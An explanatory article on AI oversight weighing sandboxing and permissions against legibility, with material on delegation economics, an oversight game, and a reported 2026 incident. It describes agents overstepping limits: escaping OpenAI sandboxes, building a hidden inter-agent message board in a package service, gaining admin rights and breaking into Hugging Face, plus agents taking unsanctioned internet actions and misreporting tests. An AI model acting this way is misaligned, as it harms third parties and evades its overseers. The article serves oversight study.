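# Legibility and restriction in AI oversight: limiting what an AI can do versus understanding what it does

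## What do restriction and legibility mean, and when do they conflict?

An AI agent is an AI that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Companies give agents work such as writing software and maintaining internal systems. An overseer has to check that work and step in when it goes wrong. The overseer can be a person, an organisation or an automated system.

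Overseers have two broad ways to keep an agent from doing harm. They can restrict it, so that it cannot do harmful things, or make it legible, so that they know what it is doing and why. Most do some of both. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers using defence-in-depth, which means layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one layer does limited damage. Legal writing also combines the two aims. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats human oversight as meaningful only if people can watch an agent in real time and override it where necessary.

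Restriction can also reduce legibility, because a limit may cut off information that the overseer needed, and an agent whose every step is clear can still wipe a database. Agents make the problem more serious. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the overseer of a conventional AI system had a single output to judge, such as a prediction or a risk score, and mainly had to ask whether it was correct. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it produces a recognizable result, and a harmful step can come anywhere among them.

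### Restriction

Every night, a retailer runs a job that copies the day's orders from its sales database into the tables its accountants use. The job has failed three nights in a row. An engineer asks an AI agent to find out why and fix it.

Restriction is any limit on what an AI can reach, do, know or output, whether somebody enforces it from outside or trains it into the AI.

| Limit on | What it covers | In the repair job |
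|---|---|---|
| Reach | The files, networks and systems the agent can get at | The agent works on copies of the script and the error log, with no network |
| Actions | What the agent may do with the things it can reach | It may read the sales database but not write to it |
| Knowledge | What the agent learned in training or has in front of it | The engineer strips customers' names from the log |
| Output | What the agent can send back, and how much | It may return a changed script and nothing else |

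The standard way to limit an agent's reach is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that cuts the agent off from other files, networks and systems. The standard way to limit its actions is a permission, which is a rule or approval that determines whether the agent may take a given action. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an AI's "affordances", the resources and opportunities open to it, from its permissions, the authorisations to use them. A connection to the sales database is an affordance. Cutting the connection restricts the agent's reach, while making it read-only restricts only the agent's actions.

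A sandbox is a limit outside the model, and an engineer can read its settings. Developers can also train a limit into the model, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. A trained limit goes wherever the model goes, but people can only infer it from the model's behavior, and anyone able to train the model further may be able to remove it.

### Legibility

Legibility is the degree to which an overseer can correctly tell what an AI is doing and why, from its actions, its reasoning or its internals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines it as the capacity to represent an agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that the people around it can follow. It distinguishes this from auditability, which is whether anyone can reconstruct the agent's actions. With a log of 4,000 commands, the engineer may be able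 to replay the whole repair without knowing what half of it was for. The Consensus therefore advises developers to build interfaces that combine plan summaries and tool records into a coherent account of each stage.

The definition needs the word "correctly" because an account can be easy to follow but false. How easily an overseer can check whether an account is correct depends on what she is looking at.

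Actions are the most reliable evidence about an agent, provided that something other than the agent records them, but they show little about its purpose. An agent that deletes 312 rows may be removing duplicates or getting rid of the rows that caused an error.

An AI's stated reasoning can directly describe its purpose. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that an overseer can read, before they answer or act. Its value depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the behaviour. Monitorability is a more practical measure. It is the degree to which monitors can catch an AI when it does something undesirable. A monitor is a person or program, now usually another AI, that reviews an agent's behaviour and can flag or block it. Even if a chain of thought omits much of what influenced the model, a monitor can still catch the plan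 to delete the awkward rows if the text mentions it.

A model's internals are its computations, and interpretability is the study of those computations to explain the model's behaviour. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, shows why people want to study them. Part of it searched through possible continuations, which a player can read as sequences of moves. Another part, a neural network trained on an enormous number of past games, estimated how promising a position was, but its estimates came with no reasons. Someone could explain a move by picking out a few continuations that happened to agree with the network's estimate. That explanation might well satisfy a listener, but it would tell them almost nothing about why the network favoured the move.

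### Control and oversight

Laws and standards often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how writers on management and on AI use the words, and distinguishes them. Control consists of operational and technical measures, such as sandboxes, rule-based limits and shutdown procedures, that constrain or stop an action before or during deployment to prevent failures. Oversight observes actions, either after the event or at the level of management and policy. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. An overseer who wants to prevent the harm she has spotted will still need some means of control.

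Whether something counts as control or oversight depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated factory line with a human inspector who rejects bad products. The inspector is a built-in control if the system includes her, and an overseer if it doesn't. Definitions of "loss of control" are similarly unsettled. Stix and colleagues found that some refer to control and others to oversight.

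Most restriction is control in this sense. Control and oversight both depend on legibility, but to different degrees. Oversight requires it, because an overseer must be able to detect failures. Control can sometimes work with less. For example, the pumps in a fuel injector work too fast for any human to supervise, but they stay within bounds because engineers have formalised in advance the situations in which the limits must apply. That condition is hard to meet. An agent repairing an unfamiliar data job will meet situations that nobody has listed, so somebody has to judge them as they arise.

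Manheim and Homewood mention a simple score for supervision, coverage × detection × remediation, which is crude but helps show how legibility and restriction are related. The score is zero if either detection or remediation is zero. Suppose a monitor reviews 90% of an agent's actions and recognises 80% of the harmful ones it reviews, and the company can repair the damage from half of those. The score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the company catches and repairs 36% of the harmful actions. Greater legibility raises the detection rate. Restriction can raise the remediation rate, because an engineer can undo most of what an agent does if it edits only copies.

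The more specific term "AI control" refers to safety measures meant to work even if the AI is trying to get round them. Developers usually combine limits on what the AI can do with monitors that review its behaviour, and test the combination assuming the AI may be working against them. AI control therefore falls on both sides of the distinction above. Manheim and Homewood, for example, class its adversarial testing as oversight.

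### Four versions of the repair

Suppose the retailer's website has begun to record refunds without a customer number, and the nightly job fails at the first such row.

In a narrow and legible version, the agent works in a sandbox on copies of the script and the log. It reports that some rows lack a customer number and that it cannot tell where they come from, and it proposes making the job skip them. The engineer recognises the rows as refunds, sees that skipping them would inflate the month's revenue, and rejects the proposal. Very little could have gone wrong, but the agent never saw the website's code, where the proper repair belongs, and the job is still broken.

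With the sandbox but no explanation, the engineer receives a rewritten 600-line script that runs without errors. Assuming the sandbox held, she knows which systems the agent could not have touched, but she doesn't know that the new script throws away refunds. Once she installs it, the sandbox no longer protects the accounts, because the harm comes from the script itself.

In another version of the example, the agent instead has broad access and gives a full and truthful account of each step. It can write to the live database, change the website's code and restart the job. It traces the fault to the website and fixes it there, which the sandboxed agent could not have done. It also states that it will clear the half-filled accounting tables before the rerun, and four seconds later it clears them, including a week of corrections that the accountants had typed in by hand. Everybody can see what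 happened and why, but the account is of limited use to someone who reads it after the tables have been cleared. *Regulating AI Agents* cautions that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work on agents, particularly where they take irreversible actions, and that people struggle to oversee systems running at superhuman speed.

The broad and opaque version has the same live access but splits the work among a model that plans, another that executes, and another that evaluates. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how exchanges between such models can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output. It also describes "tool hallucination", in which an agent makes up a tool, calls a real one with the wrong settings, or misreports what a tool returned. An agent might therefore report at the end that the job now passes its tests when one of those tests never ran.

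Restriction and legibility are therefore independent. Sandboxing an agent does not make it explain its actions any better, and an agent that explains itself better could still damage just as many systems. Most people would accept a restricted, legible agent if it could do the work, and there is little reason to want an unrestricted, opaque one, although a company may end up with one for convenience. The hard choice is between a restricted agent that explains little and one that can do much more and explains its actions well.

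### Confinement, least privilege and the boxed AI

Long before AI agents existed, computer scientists studied how to run programs they did not trust. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to its owner. He observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself. Forbidding the confined program from calling any other program is certain to work, but Lampson judged this total isolation "quite impractical", since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. Data can escape through shared storage, through channels with a legitimate purpose such as the bill for the service, or through side effects such as the load on the machine. He doubted that anyone could rigorously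 identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where closing a channel would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much information it could carry.

Lampson also noticed that a program that leaks will generally leave no sign, whereas one that does its job badly leaves wrong outputs that the customer can point to. The customer therefore has to depend on the limit most for preventing leaks, even though that is where he is least likely to find out that it failed.

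Earlier the same year, Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, had described a rule that he credited to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Under least privilege, a program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer was working on Multics, an operating system that many users shared, and he argued for the rule largely on grounds of legibility. An auditor has to check every way in which one part of a system might interfere with another, so making that interference impossible shortens the audit. Multics kept the program that processed users' commands outside the most privileged layer, so anyone certifying the traffic controller, a component inside that layer, could ignore the command program. But any program inside the layer that used pointers, variables that hold memory addresses, could reach any data there, and the auditor had to inspect every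 such program. Saltzer had found no case in which least privilege seriously conflicted with the system's functions or with other design principles.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* brought least privilege to a wider readership. The paper listed it among eight design principles and argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit for possible misuse. Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder defended this partly because it makes the restriction's own failures easier to see. A mistake in a system of grants tends to block something that should be allowed, and users soon complain, whereas a mistake in a system of prohibitions tends to let something through that nobody notices in normal use.

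All this assumed that an auditor could read a program's text. A neural network has no comparable text, and even a well-maintained sandbox does not make the network easier to understand.

Boxing applies confinement to AIs that might be smarter than the people overseeing them. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Even a perfect box lets the answers out, and a sufficiently skilled AI could use them to deceive its overseers or persuade them to give it more freedom.

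An obvious response is to narrow the channel. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so *n* answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, or 1,024 for ten answers. That leaves much less room for manipulation than a page of prose, but also much less room for reasons. An engineer who asks the boxed AI whether to install a new script, and gets "yes", cannot tell from the answer whether the AI considered the refunds. Closing the channel completely would prevent anything from escaping, but it would also prevent anyone from observing the AI, since an observation is also information leaving the box.

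### When a limit costs understanding

Restriction helps the overseer in the Multics case but hurts in the boxed AI case, and the difference seems to lie mostly in what is limited. Limits on reach and actions tend to help in the way Saltzer described, by leaving fewer possible events to rule out. Limits on output tend to hurt, because an explanation is an output. Limits on knowledge can help or hurt. An agent that never sees customers' names cannot leak them, but it also cannot tell the engineer that all the failing rows belong to the same customer.

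Oversight can also weaken in less direct ways. A model may recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and its behaviour in a sandbox is then a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere. People can receive so many permission requests that they approve them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that training aimed at other goals can make an agent's reasoning harder to read.

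The main argument for restriction is that a limit can hold whatever the AI intends. An agent without access to the live accounting tables cannot clear them, whether out of malice, by mistake or because it misread the request, and the engineer does not have to work out which. Stix and colleagues note that malfunctions might still occur even if developers solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. But a limit works only as well as it is enforced. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that exercises in breaking into general-purpose systems had all succeeded in getting information without authorisation. They attributed the difficulty of securing such systems to the need to prevent every unauthorised action.

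Understanding what an AI does can reveal dangers that nobody thought to forbid. Fail-safe defaults weaken this argument somewhat, because a system that refuses everything not expressly allowed will block many routes its designers never imagined. But these defaults don't help when every step that leads to the harm is permitted. The agent that discards refunds is allowed to edit the script because that is its job. No rule about files or tools separates the good edit from the bad one. The engineer can tell them apart only if she knows what the edit does and what the missing rows were. To keep the bad edit out of the accounts, she also needs the power to refuse it, which is a restriction.

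## When is it better to limit an agent, and when to audit it?

Economists studied a version of this choice decades before anyone deployed an AI agent. In their version, a principal delegates work to an agent, usually a person or firm such as a contractor or a bank, that knows more about the work but wants something slightly different. The principal can limit the agent's options in advance, or leave them broad and inspect what the agent does.

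### Holmström's delegation problem

Bengt Holmström gave the problem its classic form in a 1984 paper. The principal cannot use payments to steer the agent and can only decide which actions to permit. The agent then learns something the principal doesn't know, and picks the permitted action he likes best. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) describes the solution that grew out of this work as a partial restriction, which brings the agent's choices closer to what the principal wants but still lets the agent use what he knows.

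Suppose a retailer lets a contractor decide how much to spend on each repair. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and only the contractor can tell what it is. He always wants to spend $200 more than that. The retailer's loss is the square of the difference between what he spends and the right amount, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

If the contractor chooses the amount freely, he overspends by $200 every time, and the average loss is 200² = 40,000. If the retailer instead fixes the amount at $500, the loss rises to about 83,300, because the contractor's knowledge goes unused. The best ceiling, $800, reduces the loss to about 29,300. It underfunds the fifth of repairs that need more than $800, but it lowers the average loss by curbing his overspending on expensive ones. If he wants to overspend by $400, the best ceiling drops to $600. If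 he wants to overspend by $500 or more, the retailer should fix the amount itself.

The retailer can enforce the ceiling only because it can see how much the contractor spent.

### A regulator who cannot read the model

Blattner and colleagues consider a principal with that difficulty. The principal is a regulator, and the agent is a lender that chooses a prediction function, which turns facts about an applicant into a score. The function may have too many parameters for anyone to understand, or the lender may want to keep it secret, so the regulator sees only an explanation that approximates the scores by a weighted sum of a few variables. She can dictate those weights, but she has no control over anything the explanation leaves out.

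The lender's best response is to adopt the required weights and set everything else as it likes. In one of the paper's examples, a company lets a manager screen job applicants with an algorithm that uses two facts, whether an applicant has a college degree and whether the résumé has gaps. If the explanation covers only degrees, the company controls how much a degree counts and the manager controls how much a gap counts. If gaps are more common among women, the algorithm may still put women at a disadvantage.

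The company could instead insist on a fully transparent algorithm that uses only a few variables and shows every weight. It would then get exactly the weights it wanted, but lose any information the other variables could have provided about the applicants.

Blattner and colleagues derive a condition for choosing between these policies. Let P(x) be the score that the principal would most like to give an applicant with characteristics x, and A(x) the score that the agent would most like to give. When the two disagree about the right scores, allowing complex functions is better for the principal if and only if

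min E[(A(x) − P(x) − β·x₁)²] < min E[(P(x) − β·x₂)²]

Here E is the average over applicants, x₁ stands for the variables in the explanation, x₂ stands for the variables in the transparent model, and each side uses the weights β that make it smallest. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the explanation cannot express, and the right side is the part of the principal's ideal that the transparent model cannot express. Allowing only transparent models is therefore optimal when the disagreement is harder to summarise than the ideal.

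For example, suppose that degrees and gaps are unrelated, and that the manager's preferred algorithm deducts 10 points for a gap, while the company would rather deduct 6. If the company allows the complex algorithm and sees an explanation covering only degrees, the deduction is 4 points larger than it wants. If it bans the use of everything except degrees, there is no deduction, which is 6 points less than it wants. The squared errors are 16 and 36, so the company should allow the complex algorithm. But if it wanted to deduct only 2 points, the squared errors would be 64 and 4, and it should impose the ban.

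In the 2021 version of the paper, Blattner and colleagues describe the trade-off as one between bias and variance. A flexible model lets a misaligned agent bias the predictions, while a rigid one cannot adapt to new information. They conclude that the principal should leave the model unrestricted as long as the bias is small compared with her uncertainty about the world.

Restricting an agent to simple models sometimes only makes things worse. Suppose a hospital buys a screening tool from a vendor, and the two agree about how likely each kind of patient is to have the disease, but the vendor cares about a different mix of patients. This difference doesn't matter if the vendor can use a flexible model, which can be right about every kind of patient at once. Requiring a simple model creates a conflict, because the model has to compromise between kinds of patients and the vendor will choose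 the compromise that suits its own mix. This result assumes that the vendor has plenty of data and that its patients include every kind the hospital treats.

### Where to aim the explanation

An explanation can include only a few variables, and many existing tools choose the ones that best summarise the model's average behaviour. Blattner and colleagues call such a tool an agnostic explainer. They show that the principal can generally do better with a targeted explainer, which chooses the variables that best account for her disagreement with the agent.

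This is because the agent's response gives the principal control over whatever the explanation shows and leaves the agent in control of the rest. She gains nothing from controlling something they already agree about. In the hiring example, degrees may reveal more than gaps about the typical score because they vary more across applicants. But if the company and the manager agree about degrees and disagree about gaps, an explanation based on degrees is less useful for an audit, even though it summarizes the scores better.

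A regulator worried about unequal treatment of two groups should therefore ask about the variables that best predict an applicant's group, which may differ from those that best predict repayment.

### The lending study

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80% of the files to build credit scores and the rest to evaluate them. The complex score combined many small decision trees and used 518 variables to predict whether a borrower would repay, while the simple one was a weighted sum of five. Each explanation also used five variables. The lender and the regulator both wanted accurate predictions, but the regulator also wanted similar scores for minority and non-minority applicants. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses.

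They then assumed that the lender approves anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The approval gap is how much more often the lender approves non-minority applicants than minority applicants. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the actual outcome.

| Credit score | Approval gap (percentage points) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
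| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | Under 0.1 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The targeted explanation nearly closed the gap, but error was about 10% higher than with the unconstrained score. The simple scores had 18% to 22% more error and still left a gap. The targeted explanation covered factors such as average credit limits, which reflect people's access to credit, while the general one focused more on records of missed payments.

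The paper's introduction understates how well the simple model did. It states that the model reduces the gap "by only 1.0 percentage points", but the paper's results show the gap falling by 3.5 points, to 1.0 point, when the regulator chooses the simple model. The simple model therefore did about as well on fairness as the general explanation. The complex models had a clearer advantage in accuracy, but this depends on what counts as simple. A weighted sum of all 518 variables had an error of only 0.0959, so most of the simple model's extra error came from having just five variables. This makes the comparison weak evidence against inherently interpretable models (models that people can read directly) in general.

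In a second test, the regulator cared only about how well the score would predict repayment in a recession. The unconstrained complex score had an error of 0.1778 in the simulated recession, slightly worse than the 0.1752 of the regulator's simple model, so without an audit this regulator would have been better off insisting on transparency. A general explanation reduced the complex score's error to 0.1564, and a targeted one reduced it to 0.1555. Targeting made little difference because the variables that predicted ordinary defaults were also strong predictors of default in a recession.

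These are simulations on real credit files. The researchers calculated how a lender would respond to each rule but did not test the rules on actual lenders, who might respond differently.

### A break-even calculation

The restriction in the lending study makes the model legible, because a regulator who insists on a five-variable score knows exactly how it works. A sandbox reduces the harm an AI agent can do but doesn't make the agent easier to understand.

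Take an illustrative case with invented numbers. A broad agent does work worth 10 on each job and can do harm of 10,000. A restricted agent does work worth 6 and can do harm of 1,000. Each misbehaves on one job in a hundred, and a monitor catches some of the misbehaviour in time to prevent the harm. On average, a job is then worth

value of the work − misbehaviour rate × share missed × harm

If the monitor catches half of the restricted agent's misbehaviour, the restricted agent is worth 6 − 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 1 per job. The broad agent is worth 10 − 100 × the share of its misbehaviour that the monitor misses, so it is better only if the monitor catches over 91%. If the monitor catches none of the restricted agent's misbehaviour, the restricted agent is worth 6 − 10 = −4, and the threshold for the broad agent drops to 86%.

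The thresholds are high because the broad agent's additional work is worth only 4, while its expected harm without a monitor is 100, compared with 10 for the restricted agent. A moderately good monitor would prevent far too little of that harm to make the broad agent the better choice.

At the lower threshold, both agents lose 4 per job, so the company would do better to use neither. The broad agent is worth using only if the monitor catches over 90% of its misbehaviour, and the restricted agent only if the monitor catches over 40%. If the restriction itself cuts the monitor's catch rate from 50% to zero, the restricted agent goes from useful to harmful, but that alone is no reason to switch to the broad agent.

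The more harm the broad agent could do, the more of its misbehaviour the monitor must catch. If the possible harm were 100,000 and nothing else changed, the monitor would have to catch over 99.1%, and at a million, over 99.91%. Averages may also understate the case for restriction, since a company bankrupted by a single disaster could not make up the loss over later jobs.

When harm is irreversible, the monitor must also be fast enough to prevent it. Suppose a tenth of the broad agent's misbehaviour does irreversible damage before anyone can step in. Even a monitor that recognises every case would then prevent only 90% of the harm, which is below the 91% threshold. Because better detection could not prevent the rest, the company would have to delay the agent's actions, make them reversible or take away its access.

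The calculation depends heavily on the misbehaviour rate, which nobody knows for a new agent. The table keeps the other numbers the same and assumes the monitor catches half of the restricted agent's misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour rate | Value of the restricted agent per job | Share of the broad agent's misbehaviour that the monitor must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.95 | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.5 | Over 55% |
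| 1 in 100 | 1 | Over 91% |
| 1 in 10 | −44 | Over 99%, or the company should use neither agent |

Two people who agree about everything else could reach opposite conclusions if one expects misbehaviour on one job in 10,000 and the other on one in 100. A low rate is hard to establish by testing. If an agent completes 300 independent test jobs without misbehaving, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. The broad agent is better without any monitoring if the rate is below about 1 in 2,400, and it would take around 7,100 clean jobs to establish that with the same confidence. Even then, the test jobs would have to resemble the real ones, and the agent would have to behave the same way in both. Similarly, a monitor's catch rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another.

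### Auditing something that can adapt

In the lending model, the lender can adapt to the audit by moving its own preferences into whatever the explanation leaves out, but it cannot falsify the explanation, because the regulator derives it by regression on the lender's actual scores. An AI agent itself produces much of what its overseer sees, such as its plan or its chain of thought. These accounts could change to satisfy the audit while the agent's behaviour stayed the same. The economic result therefore applies better to audits of commands, files and other records that the agent does not write.

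Penalties may also work differently for AI agents than for lenders. In their 2021 version, Blattner and colleagues assume an infinite penalty for failing an audit, so every lender makes sure to pass. A company can retrain an AI agent or shut it down, but the agent won't necessarily change its behaviour to avoid this.

A targeted audit also requires the auditor to know what to look for. The theory assumes that the regulator knows how the lender's aims differ from hers. An engineer who suspects that an agent is discarding awkward rows can compare the number of rows before and after its repair. Without a specific suspicion, she may have to settle for a general summary. In the lending study, the general explanation achieved most of the improvement in both tests, which is somewhat encouraging. But those tests involved one known kind of decision, and an agent with shell access can go wrong in ways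 that no one thought to include in the summary.

Lessons about timing are harder to apply to agents. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes rules that apply before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. It favours the middle stage in many cases, because a regulator can then test the actual model before it harms anyone. Rules about training have to be cruder because the model does not exist yet, and rules about outcomes may penalise a lender for results caused by a recession. The paper also notes that human decision-makers offer no comparable middle stage, since nobody can write out in full how a loan officer will decide, and cautions that inspecting a complex model may cost more than checking its results.

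Testing an AI agent in advance is less informative than testing a credit score. A regulator can run a credit score on thousands of old applications and see exactly what it would have decided. The retailer can test its agent before the nightly job fails, but the repair doesn't exist yet, and the agent's actions will depend on what it finds in the logs. Some of the auditing therefore has to happen while the agent works, when it may be seconds away from clearing a database table.

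### Letting the agent ask for a check

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) proposes having the AI help decide which steps need checking. At each step, an existing AI suggests an action, and a control policy added to it chooses either to "play", which carries out the action, or to "ask". At the same time, a human chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the policy asks and she oversees.

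Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain assumptions, if the AI benefits from playing instead of asking in some situation, switching to playing cannot make the human worse off. They assume that the interaction is a "Markov potential game", meaning that whenever one player changes policy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as a single function that both players share. The human's payoff is then the shared function plus a remainder that depends only on the AI's policy. They also assume that this remainder does not fall when the AI plays instead of asking, which they call the "ask-burden" assumption.

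If the AI gains by playing, the shared function must have risen by the same amount. The human's payoff rises by that amount plus the change in the remainder, which is zero or more, so the human cannot lose.

Both assumptions are demanding. The second excludes some cases in which the human benefits from the questions themselves, such as when an engineer learns from them how the system works. Giving the AI and the human identical rewards is the simplest way to satisfy both assumptions, but it makes the result almost automatic, since whatever is better for one is better for the other.

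Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for rewards that are nearly identical. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, a change that benefits the AI can reduce the human's total reward by no more than 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40. In the paper's gridworld, a simulated map with patches of lava, the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 50 for stepping into lava. A difference in rewards no larger than the penalty for one question therefore allows a loss almost as large as the penalty for the accident oversight was meant to prevent. Actual losses may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

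A second theorem applies when some pair of policies never takes an unsafe action and both players share a reward that penalises unsafe actions and the effort of asking and overseeing. In that case, there is a safe pair of policies that uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the effort further by changing only their own policy without giving up safety. Someone still has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe.

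The researchers also trained language models to play the game in 144 simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with one model playing the AI and another playing the human. By the end of training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the model in the human role oversaw at 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones. Such selective asking would spare a human overseer many needless requests. But the researchers had marked the risky steps and set the penalties themselves, and a risky step always ended safely if the AI asked and the other model oversaw. The experiment shows that models can learn to ask when training rewards it, but not whether they would recognise dangers that nobody had marked, or whether a real person would respond as reliably.

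Overman and Bayati present the game as a complement to AI control. It is meant for a cooperative AI whose overseers may trust it too much or be unable to keep up with it. An AI that preferred to avoid a check could play, so the retailer would still need a limit such as a read-only connection.

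## What does a sandbox prevent, and what did the 2026 OpenAI breach show?

A sandbox enforces limits, like that read-only connection, from outside the agent, so they apply even if the agent never asks for a check. In July 2026, AI agents escaped their sandboxes at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published an unusually detailed account of what the sandboxes stopped, what they let through, and how much staff could have seen at the time.

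### Files and networks

A sandbox has to control which files an agent can access and which network addresses it can reach. If the retailer's agent can read only copies of the script and the error log but has an open internet connection, it could send any customer names in the log to anyone. If it has no connection but can change every file on the engineer's computer, it could wipe her work. *Sandboxing Coding Agents*, by the software developer Holloran (2026), therefore recommends both kinds of isolation and adds that owners must keep secrets such as passwords away from the agent.

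Engineers usually build a sandbox as a container or a virtual machine. A container gives the agent its own files and programs but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so it is generally harder to escape. Both can fail. *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, from iximiuz Labs, concludes that "containers don't contain", because kernels have flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot hold an agent with modern hacking skills because there is too much software for the agent to attack, and even adding a display increases the amount.

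A sandbox is attractive because whoever sets it up needs no theory of the agent's motives. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards had steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. A sandbox limits the damage directly, whatever caused the failure.

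Most useful work requires some access outside the sandbox. The retailer's agent may find that the script depends on a software library missing from its copy, and it cannot test a repair without that library. The engineer could let the agent contact a short list of approved addresses or fetch libraries from an internal store. Holloran warns that a list of approved addresses is also a channel out of the sandbox.

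When a sandbox has an opening, its designers also need to decide what the agent may do with whatever it reaches. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of a gym's agent whose authority covered which system it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the sandbox worked as designed but permitted more than the testers intended, and agents did harm without escaping it. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and that in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to contribute malicious code to a public software project.

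### Blocking and recording

*Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020), a set of university course notes, explains that security researchers also use sandboxes to watch suspicious software. Blocking and recording are separate functions. A firewall can refuse a connection without recording the attempt, and logging a harmful connection does not stop it. Even a complete log may be hard to interpret. If an agent writes a note to another agent in a store of software packages, the log may show only an ordinary-looking request to the store.

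OpenAI wanted its sandboxes to limit what its agents could do and to make their actions visible. It lists both uncontrolled outside connections and poor visibility into a model's network actions among the risks that its controls were supposed to address. Saltzer argued for least privilege because it leaves an auditor fewer routes to check. Sending the agents' traffic through a few internal services should have helped for the same reason, but someone still has to check those routes.

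### The package service becomes a message board

OpenAI trained and tested its models in containers, using a separate one for each run. An agent typically had a command line, Python and a way to install software. Some runs also had limited access to web pages through a central service. To install packages, agents used Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI hosted internally so that the containers would not have to contact public sites. All the agents used the same password for it.

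On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed, but it wrote a file to the service while trying. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. On May 13, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own.

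OpenAI stresses that the agents needed no security flaw to build this message board. They used the password they had been given for installing packages. By May 26, however, they had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly using information from the board. On June 26, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym obtained administrator rights over the service.

Staff saw signs of trouble several times before they understood what was happening.

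| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing that stopped the activity |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
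| July 5 | Artifactory had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter rules and withdrew the shared password from new runs |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual requests connected with Artifactory | They stopped the ExploitGym runs and began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

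The people who responded on June 27 had essentially the right diagnosis two weeks before the break-in. But according to OpenAI, when staff repaired the service in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software using one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

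*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of what the agents did next. Two of the three researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

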